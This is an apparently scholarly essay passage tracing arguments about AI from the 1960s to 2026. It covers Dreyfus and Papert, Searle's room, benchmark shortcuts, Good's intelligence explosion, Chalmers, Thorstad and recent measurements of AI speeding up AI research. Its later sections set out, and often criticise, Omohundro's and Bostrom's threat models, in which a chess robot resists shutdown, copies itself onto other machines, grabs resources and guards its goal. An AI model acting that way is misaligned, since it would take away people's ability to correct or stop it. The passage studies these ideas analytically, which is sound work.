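Shakey's builders thought the article was overheated, and one of them, Peter Hart, recalls that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". Descendants of their methods now find routes on digital maps and warn drivers who drift out of lane. Darrach's article also contained a better guide to how much work remained than Minsky's predicted dates. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that "Mary had a little lamb" didn't mean she ate it for lunch.

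### The monkey and the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success at a narrow task, such as pushing blocks, as evidence that the same path leads to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and criticized researchers who believed they had been "inching along a continuum" that ended in AI, so that any improvement counted as progress, "no matter how trivial". His brother Stuart, an engineer whom Mitchell quotes, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

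The comparison is a good one because the monkey does get measurably closer to the moon. But every tree has a top, and the monkey cannot tell from the first ten metres how tall this one is. To expect further progress, one needs some reason to think that what worked near the ground will keep working higher up.

The programs of the 1960s gave a definite reason to think the opposite. They solved problems by searching through possibilities, whose number multiplies with each step ahead. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) takes 7 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves at any point in checkers, and 30 for chess. Looking n moves ahead then means considering about 7ⁿ sequences in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess, or roughly 118,000 and 729 million for six moves. Situations outside board games offer more than thirty options at a time. *Making a Mind Versus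 Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, quotes a passage in which Sir James Lighthill, whose 1973 report led to sharp cuts in British AI research, blamed much of the field's disappointment on this "combinatorial explosion".

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating early success as a good reason to expect eventual success. Eventual success may still be possible. Hubert Dreyfus held the stronger belief that digital computers faced a barrier they would not get past.

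### Dreyfus's barrier and Papert's reply

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s. According to Brey, students told him that Minsky's laboratory was making philosophy obsolete. The RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Stuart worked, then hired Dreyfus to assess Newell and Simon's programs. RAND published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 over their objections.

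Brey describes three assumptions that Dreyfus found behind the AI of the time and rejected. The psychological assumption is that people think by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that everything people know could be written as rules that hold regardless of context, even if people don't use such rules. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate, definite facts that the rules can describe. The epistemological assumption, which is very close to the Dartmouth conjecture, matters most for the prospects of AI, because if it is true, a computer could match people while working quite differently from a brain.

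One of Dreyfus's examples was a bet on a horse race. A gambler can study the horses' past performance, but a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. No list of such factors is ever complete, so a program that tries to check them all will never finish, and one that checks only some will sometimes miss the one that matters. Adding a rule about what to ignore doesn't help much, because the program would need another rule to determine when the first applies. People somehow notice what is relevant without going through a list, and Dreyfus thought that digital computers could not.

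Papert's reply was furious, and in several places it was right. He pointed out that gamblers miss things too. Dreyfus had shown that a machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but so does every intelligent human, and the comparison looks damaging only if one imagines a person who never overlooks anything. Papert also objected that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could succeed. He complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, and wrote that his theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had studied the "puny machines" of the first decade, and a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do what they could not.

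Dreyfus had said that the field was stagnating after its early successes. Papert answered by comparing it to aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while none of the engineers then working on supersonic airliners could build an aeroplane alone. An outsider who judged each engineer by the planes he had finished would mistake a maturing science for a stagnating one.

A chess game also supported Papert's case against Dreyfus. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. While a later paper by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant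 advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the barrier had failed. If it wasn't, because it could not beat the world champion, the barrier lay beyond what most people can do, and machines might reach ordinary human ability without meeting it.

Both men turned out to be partly wrong. Dreyfus was right that writing down rules would not produce common sense, as the makers of expert systems found out. He was wrong that significant progress would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", since today's language models run on digital computers. Papert was right about capacity, but in 1969 he came close to making the mistake he had accused Dreyfus of. In their book *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky showed that a learning network with a single layer of artificial neurons would have to be absurdly large to do certain simple tasks. They left it as a research problem whether more layers would help,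 but added their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI took the matter as settled, but today's language models are built from networks with many layers.

The perceptron, which Papert and Minsky were criticising, had perhaps the silliest press coverage of any early machine. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Yet it was an ancestor of today's general systems, and the theorem provers and chess programs contributed much less to them, although they looked far more intelligent. In 1970 there were therefore apparently good reasons to choose the wrong path to general intelligence.

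### Searle's room

Dreyfus expected the machines to fail, but John Searle, another philosopher, was willing to assume they would succeed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read, so he looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the shapes it prescribes. The book is so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer that follows the same rules has nothing he lacks. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was attacking the view, which he called "strong AI", that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

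The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the man, the book and the boxes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. A determined opponent can say that his head would then contain a second mind that does understand it, a claim that is hard to believe but also hard to refute.

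People worried about machines can leave this dispute unresolved, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument can't imply a limit on what machines will be able to do. He observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a simulated addition gives the right sum, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov even if it was only simulating chess. Answering letters is like addition in this respect, so the room could put Chinese-speaking clerks out of work even if nothing in it understands Chinese. Something similar is true of a system that sets prices or chooses targets.

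### Tests that measure less than their names suggest

People also use "understand" for something that does show in behaviour. A pupil who understands fractions, rather than having memorised the answers, can use them on a problem she hasn't seen before. In roughly this sense, Mitchell argued in 2021 that neural networks still did not understand their data. They made errors no human would make when a situation differed from their training, and had trouble applying what they had learned to new tasks.

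Mitchell restated the first-step fallacy as the mistake of placing narrow and general intelligence on one continuum. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. She thinks that other bad habits make the mistake tempting. We assume that what is hard for us is hard for machines, so a computer that wins at chess seems close to general intelligence, although walking down a crowded pavement is harder for it. We suppose that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body or emotions, so a big enough computer should be enough. We also describe programs in words made for people. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised researchers who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything.

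Mitchell found the same problem in the names of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. By 2021 machines had outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and CNN had run the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". She objects that these tests cover only a small part of what their names suggest, and that a machine can often do well on them by using a shortcut. For example, a test may ask whether one sentence follows from another. If the answer is usually yes when the sentences share most of their words, a program may learn only to check for shared words, and so infer "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

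Exams for people rely on the assumption that a score reflects a wider ability. Someone who passes a reading exam can nearly always read a lease or a recipe too, because there is hardly any other way for a person to pass. With a new kind of machine, somebody has to check whether this assumption holds, and until then a high score is evidence only of ability at the test. Benchmarks are still useful, because as a system does well on more unlike tests, including some written after its training, it becomes less plausible that it found a separate shortcut for each.

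Some of Mitchell's examples soon became outdated. She listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected, and ChatGPT was released the following year.

### What general-purpose models have changed

The early critics were talking about programs that each did one thing. The program on Simon's list that designed motors, for example, couldn't play checkers. The leading models of 2026 can do different kinds of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can research a topic and then build a website about it.

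This breadth refutes one version of the critics' case, which holds that getting better at a narrow task can never lead to breadth. Much of a language model's training consists of a single narrow task, predicting the next piece of text, and that training produced broad abilities, much as Agüera y Arcas argues.

Astra could do many kinds of tasks, but not reliably. It scored well short of perfect on realistic office tasks and on workflows with many steps. Mitchell's objection applies even to those scores, since a test of office tasks covers only part of what an office worker does.

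Papert's complaint about superhuman humans also applies to office work. People make mistakes at it too, especially when the work is new to them, so an imperfect score doesn't by itself show that a model lacks an ordinary person's general intelligence. An imperfect score matters more for displacement, because an employer compares a machine with the trained staff it might replace.

Models can also be expected to do better at tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically. McCarthy and colleagues hinted at this in the Dartmouth proposal, where they called a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Finding a proof in formal logic may be extremely hard, but it is well-defined in this sense. A model can try something, find out that it fails and try something else, and its developers can train it on any number of other well-defined problems. Even the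 unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas nobody has a mechanical test for whether a research report has found the main point.

This is close to the distinction Simon drew in 1957 between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He thought much too early that computers were about to take on the ill-structured ones. They do so now, since any chatbot will draft a sick-leave policy, but it is harder to tell how well they do it.

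The surviving form of the first-step fallacy therefore concerns the kinds of task a machine can do, not the number. It is still a mistake to infer from a machine's success on tasks with easily checked answers that it will do equally well on tasks without them, or to infer by what year it will. If a model proves a hard theorem, that is good evidence that it can prove others and fair evidence that it can write software, which programmers can also test. It is much weaker evidence that the model could run a research group. Finding that out requires trying the model on that work, and trying again with the next model. People who expect a barrier should be just as careful about what they infer from failures. Dreyfus judged chess programs by the ones he knew about, and a newer one beat him before his next paper was published.

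## From human-level machines to machines far beyond humans, 1965 to 2010

In the 1960s, while Simon and Minsky were predicting when machines would match people, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Turing during the war, was asking what would happen after machines reached that level. His answer, which he developed over several years, is still the main support for step 3, that machines which reach the human level will go on to far exceed it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes a 1959 report in which Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the same idea in 1949, suggesting that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, but that those above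 it might build machines more complex than themselves.

### Good's last invention

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated to 1965, began by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The argument that made the paper famous is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
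2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

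Good's third line needs defence, because a machine might be better than any human designer and still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than the best of theirs, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successive machine.

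However, each machine could be more intelligent than the last without intelligence ever rising very far. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original maker. Good had a reason to expect a succession of better machines, but for an explosion he also needed the improvements to stay large and come quickly.

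He also compared the machine with "any man", but no one designs a computer alone. A machine that outthinks every individual may still be worse at designing computers than the thousands of people who made it, with all their equipment. Running thousands of copies of the machine would close this gap, if there were enough computers to run them.

Good's definition starts with a machine already far beyond people, so his 1965 argument doesn't explain how to get there from the human level, but his earlier article, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), does. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than one matching an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach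 it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

Good was wrong about the dates, but he was more careful about the argument than many people who quote him. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, machines would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information, would almost certainly transform scientific research, and would translate languages and write rather uninspired poetry. But the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred human geniuses. In a note he considered whether a brain could have too many neurons to organise, as firms and countries can be too large. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design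 its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead.

Chalmers quotes Good's famous passage about the "last invention" but stops just before the proviso about docility. Without the proviso, the passage sounds like a promise of leisure, but Good thought people would still need a way to control the machine. He hoped the machine itself would tell them how, which means it would have to be docile before anyone had learned how to keep it docile.

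### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

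Vinge described four ways it might happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was his main reason for confidence in the date. He suspected linking people to computers would be the easiest. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

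He expected a runaway by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests an adaptation by letting animals live or die. People can test an idea in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and computers would run such tests much faster still. Progress would then lead to still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". But imagination only saves time when the result is already predictable. A chemist who doesn't know whether two substances react still has to mix them and wait, and thinking a million times faster wouldn't shorten the reaction.

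Vinge also thought it would take more than speed to go far beyond humans. He called a human-like mind that was only faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". "Strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

This is partly why he used the word "singularity", which he had introduced in 1983, for a point beyond which existing models of the world would no longer work. This idea makes his forecast hard to check, because someone who says that nobody can predict what follows the singularity can't also give much evidence about it.

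He did say what failure would look like. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most experts believed, or if nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Chips kept improving well past that date, so the clearest sign of failure he gave didn't appear, and the period he predicted runs until 2030.

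### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers set out to show sceptics exactly what they would have to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, he argued:

1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI within centuries.
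2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

A "defeater" is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, and a general lack of interest. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle, because "it will happen unless something stops it" is true of nearly anything. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would refute a premise rather than count as a defeater.

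For premise 1 he relied chiefly on the possibility of simulating a brain and on the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. For premise 2 he argued that people would probably create AI by what he called an extendible method, one they could easily improve. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not extendible. "If we have better sex", he noted, it does not follow that the babies will be geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it cleverer either. But most computer programs and machine learning methods can be improved.

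Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion, and Chalmers noted that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can make the next 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original maker. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

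His evidence was thin. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad made two criticisms of this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and both seem right. The first is that it is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The second is that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

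A journal invited commentaries on Chalmers's paper and got 26. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole case might depend on it. The most telling objection came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who pointed out that the same reasoning seems to apply to teaching. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

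Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because a pupil's brain can hold only so much. Someone defending Good's argument can reply that machines are different because they can be given bigger brains. But the parody shows that the form of the argument proves nothing unless we also know how much each improvement helps with the next.

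### The growth law

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let I be the intelligence of the best machine, on a scale where it starts at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = kIᵖ

The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence is rising. The constant k sets the pace at the start, and the exponent p determines how much a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. With k = 0.1 a year, intelligence begins by rising at 10% a year whatever p is. What happens afterwards depends entirely on p:

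| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | infinite |

The formulas behind the rows are I = (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, I = e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2, where t is the number of years. When p = 1, growth is exponential, so intelligence rises by the same percentage each year. As the machine improves, that percentage falls if p is less than 1 and rises if p is more than 1. With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

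Any p above 1 eventually gives an infinite value, though with p = 1.1 it takes a hundred years. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would keep any machine from becoming infinitely intelligent, but he thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the limit.

The proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1 if every generation of machines takes equally long to design the next. But each generation might also work faster than the last. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, argued in 1985 that once human-level machines were designing computer chips, each improvement in speed would bring the next one sooner. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take four years. This "speed explosion" has the same form as p = 2.

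The dispute is over whether the returns to intelligence rise or fall, and by how much. Even if they fall, machines need not stay close to the human level. With p = 0.5, intelligence still reaches 36 times its starting value after a century, which would be far beyond us on this scale, without an explosion. Someone who rejects the explosion has a reason to expect more time, but may still have to accept step 3.

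### Whether there is one thing to measure

All these figures depend on intelligence being a quantity, and it isn't clear what "2.72 times as intelligent" means. IQ scores don't clarify this, since they mainly show how people rank against each other, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70.

The choice of scale can even make the explosion disappear. If the same machines are measured by J = 1 − 1/I, the runaway machine of the bottom row goes from 0 to 1 over the ten years, gaining a tenth each year. Chalmers saw the general problem, and wrote that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He therefore restricted it to scales that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence. That is reasonable, but our ordinary idea is vague about how much more intelligent one thing is than another, and vaguer still above the human level.

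Intelligence may not fall on a single scale. Müller complains that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on superintelligence, seem to assume that it does, so that all intelligent beings can be ranked, yet neither discusses intelligence at any length. A program may be better than a person at algebra but worse at noticing that a friend is upset, and there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

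Chalmers answers by leaving intelligence out of the argument. He needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can make a system that programs better still. If other abilities tend to rise with it, they will grow too. This improves the argument, because people can test programming, but it also makes the conclusion more modest. Chalmers thought it plausible that the ability to do science would rise along with a self-amplifying ability, and much less plausible that the capacity to be happy would. An explosion in programming might produce a machine with superhuman mathematical ability and ordinary political judgement, which would matter a good deal for whether such machines could take control.

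### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to ours. Defenders of the singularity expect intelligence to accelerate until machines are several orders of magnitude beyond us, and he thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth usually stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous model published in 1960, it became infinite by 2026, but the actual population at the start of that year was a little over eight billion.

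The demand for evidence is a fair objection to anyone who is confident of an intelligence explosion within months. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The demand is a weaker objection to Chalmers, who allowed decades or centuries, and weaker still to someone who expects only that machines will keep improving after they surpass humans.

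Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, by putting vastly more money and labour into research. The productivity of that research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

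However, harder problems need not slow progress if the amount of research grows fast enough. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that the amount they do in a given time doubles whenever their intelligence doubles. If each doubling of intelligence requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If each requires three times as much, progress will slow down. Each doubling will take the same time if the research required exactly doubles, which is the case when p = 1.

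The history of chips falls on the fast side of that line. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. Machines, unlike human researchers, could possibly double in number every two years. Thorstad could reply, surely correctly, that doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double anyone's research output. So falling research productivity doesn't settle the matter, which also depends on how much extra research a gain in machine intelligence yields.

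As Thorstad points out, bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Even a brilliant chip design has to wait for mines, power stations and factories. The parts of the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Machines might get around some of these limits by finding better software for existing chips, but it would be surprising if they got around all of them at once.

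Chalmers could keep his conclusion by counting a shortage of chips or energy as a defeater, but that would make the conclusion less useful. People who want to know whether to expect superintelligence care about shortages as much as about whether it would be possible without them.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

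The chess example is weaker than it looks. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Steady growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly ask defenders of the intelligence explosion which scale they mean, but he also has to choose one.

### AI at work on AI

Good had to imagine machines helping to design their successors. Researchers can now measure some of this help, though not easily. In February METR (2026) reported that recent models were materially speeding up software developers, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed experienced ones. It also warned of problems with its method, a randomised trial. In July METR (2026) put self-reported gains in researchers' productivity at around twofold in one source and fourfold in another, and urged a great deal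 of caution about both. People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Also, a researcher who does half of a job four times as fast and the other half at the old speed completes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

AI might be able to ease the bottleneck in experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which uses expensive computing power, or compute. Deciding which experiments to run is part of what they call research taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount of it.

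Tests of AI research ability don't yet show how much machines can contribute here. According to METR, a few good benchmarks test whether AI agents can improve the algorithms used to train AI, but most give no human score for comparison, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work. The problems are also often unlike those at the frontier, so an agent might do well on textbook examples, the easy fish in Thorstad's pond, and still have nothing to add to algorithms that experts have already refined.

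Even excellent taste would not remove the bottleneck, because some ideas can only be shown to work in a very large model, which takes time to train. *Research is exploration*, a comment on an online forum, adds that taste comes from running experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on, so even an excellent judge needs new results.

At least in safety research, models still seem to be worse than people at judging a proposal before anyone has carried it out. Anthropic gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced humans. The researchers' verdicts can also be wrong, so the gap may partly reflect differences of opinion.

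If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, models should be improving faster. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented such models without help from AI. A new kind of model can also increase the rate of progress just once, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the rate to keep increasing year after year.

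After two years, the three machines in the table have intelligence levels of 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25, which no existing test could distinguish. Even on the curve that becomes infinite in year ten, intelligence takes five years to double.

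## From greater intelligence to loss of human control, up to 2014

A machine could be far more intelligent than any human being and still do whatever people told it to. I. J. Good saw this problem when he added that the last invention had to be docile. Turing spoke of machines taking control but never said why they would. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument, which concern power and aims, have to explain why. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made an early attempt to do so.

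### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people had dismissed Butler because they thought this meant a machine must always remain subject to its makers. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned by reviewing past games. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

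Wiener worried mainly that machines could act faster than people can follow, even without being more intelligent than them. By the time people understand what a machine is doing, it may have finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no information about where his legs are.

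Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points even as the country was destroyed. Wiener also recalled "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

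This is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, which can arise without superintelligence or hostility. But it doesn't show how machines could come to dominate people, because the owner can turn the bottle factory off as soon as he looks in the warehouse, and nothing in the factory will resist.

Wiener went further in another argument, writing that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters, and he expected the same of machines as they improved. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own that did not come from his master, and Wiener didn't explain where a machine would get wishes that competed with its owner's.

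### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented a paper called "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference on AGI in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2008) asked what harm could come from building a robot to play chess. He answered that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

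In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that the robot would do all this without being programmed to, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more energy and computing power, which would let it play more and better chess, and no reason to care who loses them. It has a reason to protect the goal itself, too. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later post on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would resist even an attempt to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why the robot has a reason to stay on, while adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

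Omohundro expected very different machines to end up reasoning in this way, and he based this on a theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. He will go round in circles, spending money on every leg and never getting anywhere he likes better. The theorem says that an agent who wants to avoid all such losses must act as if it gave every outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

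EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the action. Omohundro thought competition would push machines towards choosing actions by this calculation, and that a machine able to rewrite its own program would remove its remaining inconsistencies before anyone could exploit them.

But the theorem doesn't restrict what the utilities are. A machine that gave the highest utility to stopping whenever someone asked it to would be consistent. So the theorem may imply that advanced machines will pursue their goals efficiently, but the danger has to come from the goals.

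Omohundro's example assumes that the chess robot understands it is a machine that can be unplugged. Deep Blue, a real chess program, did not try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it chose only among chess moves, and no chess move affects the power supply. The example also shifts the robot's goal from playing good chess to playing as much chess as possible, forever. Only the second goal gives the robot a reason to resist being unplugged after a game.

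### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The theses became central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them to a wide public.

The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach, or to making paperclips.

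Bostrom argues that a machine would need more than skill at finding means to ends to realise that paperclips are not worth it, although many people feel that anything so clever would realise this. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, but a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

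The thesis seems right, but it is only a claim about what is possible. It defeats the argument that a superintelligence must be good, but gives no reason to think that one would be bad. To supply a reason, Bostrom adds that simple goals such as calculating pi are probably easier to build into a machine than human values. This was more plausible in 2012 than it is now. Today's leading models first learn to predict human writing, and it isn't obvious that a single strange goal would be easier to give them than something like ordinary decency.

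The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, without having a drive to do so.

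Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent with poor technology or equally powerful rivals may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. His clearest case is therefore a single superintelligence that has no rivals and can expand with very little effort, which is also the case furthest from anything that exists.

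### From digits of pi to a conflict with people

Bostrom's example of calculating pi is useful because the goal sounds so harmless. Suppose that a company sets a machine to work on it. The machine will come into conflict with people if all of the following are true:

1. The goal has no end. More digits are always better, and there is no deadline.
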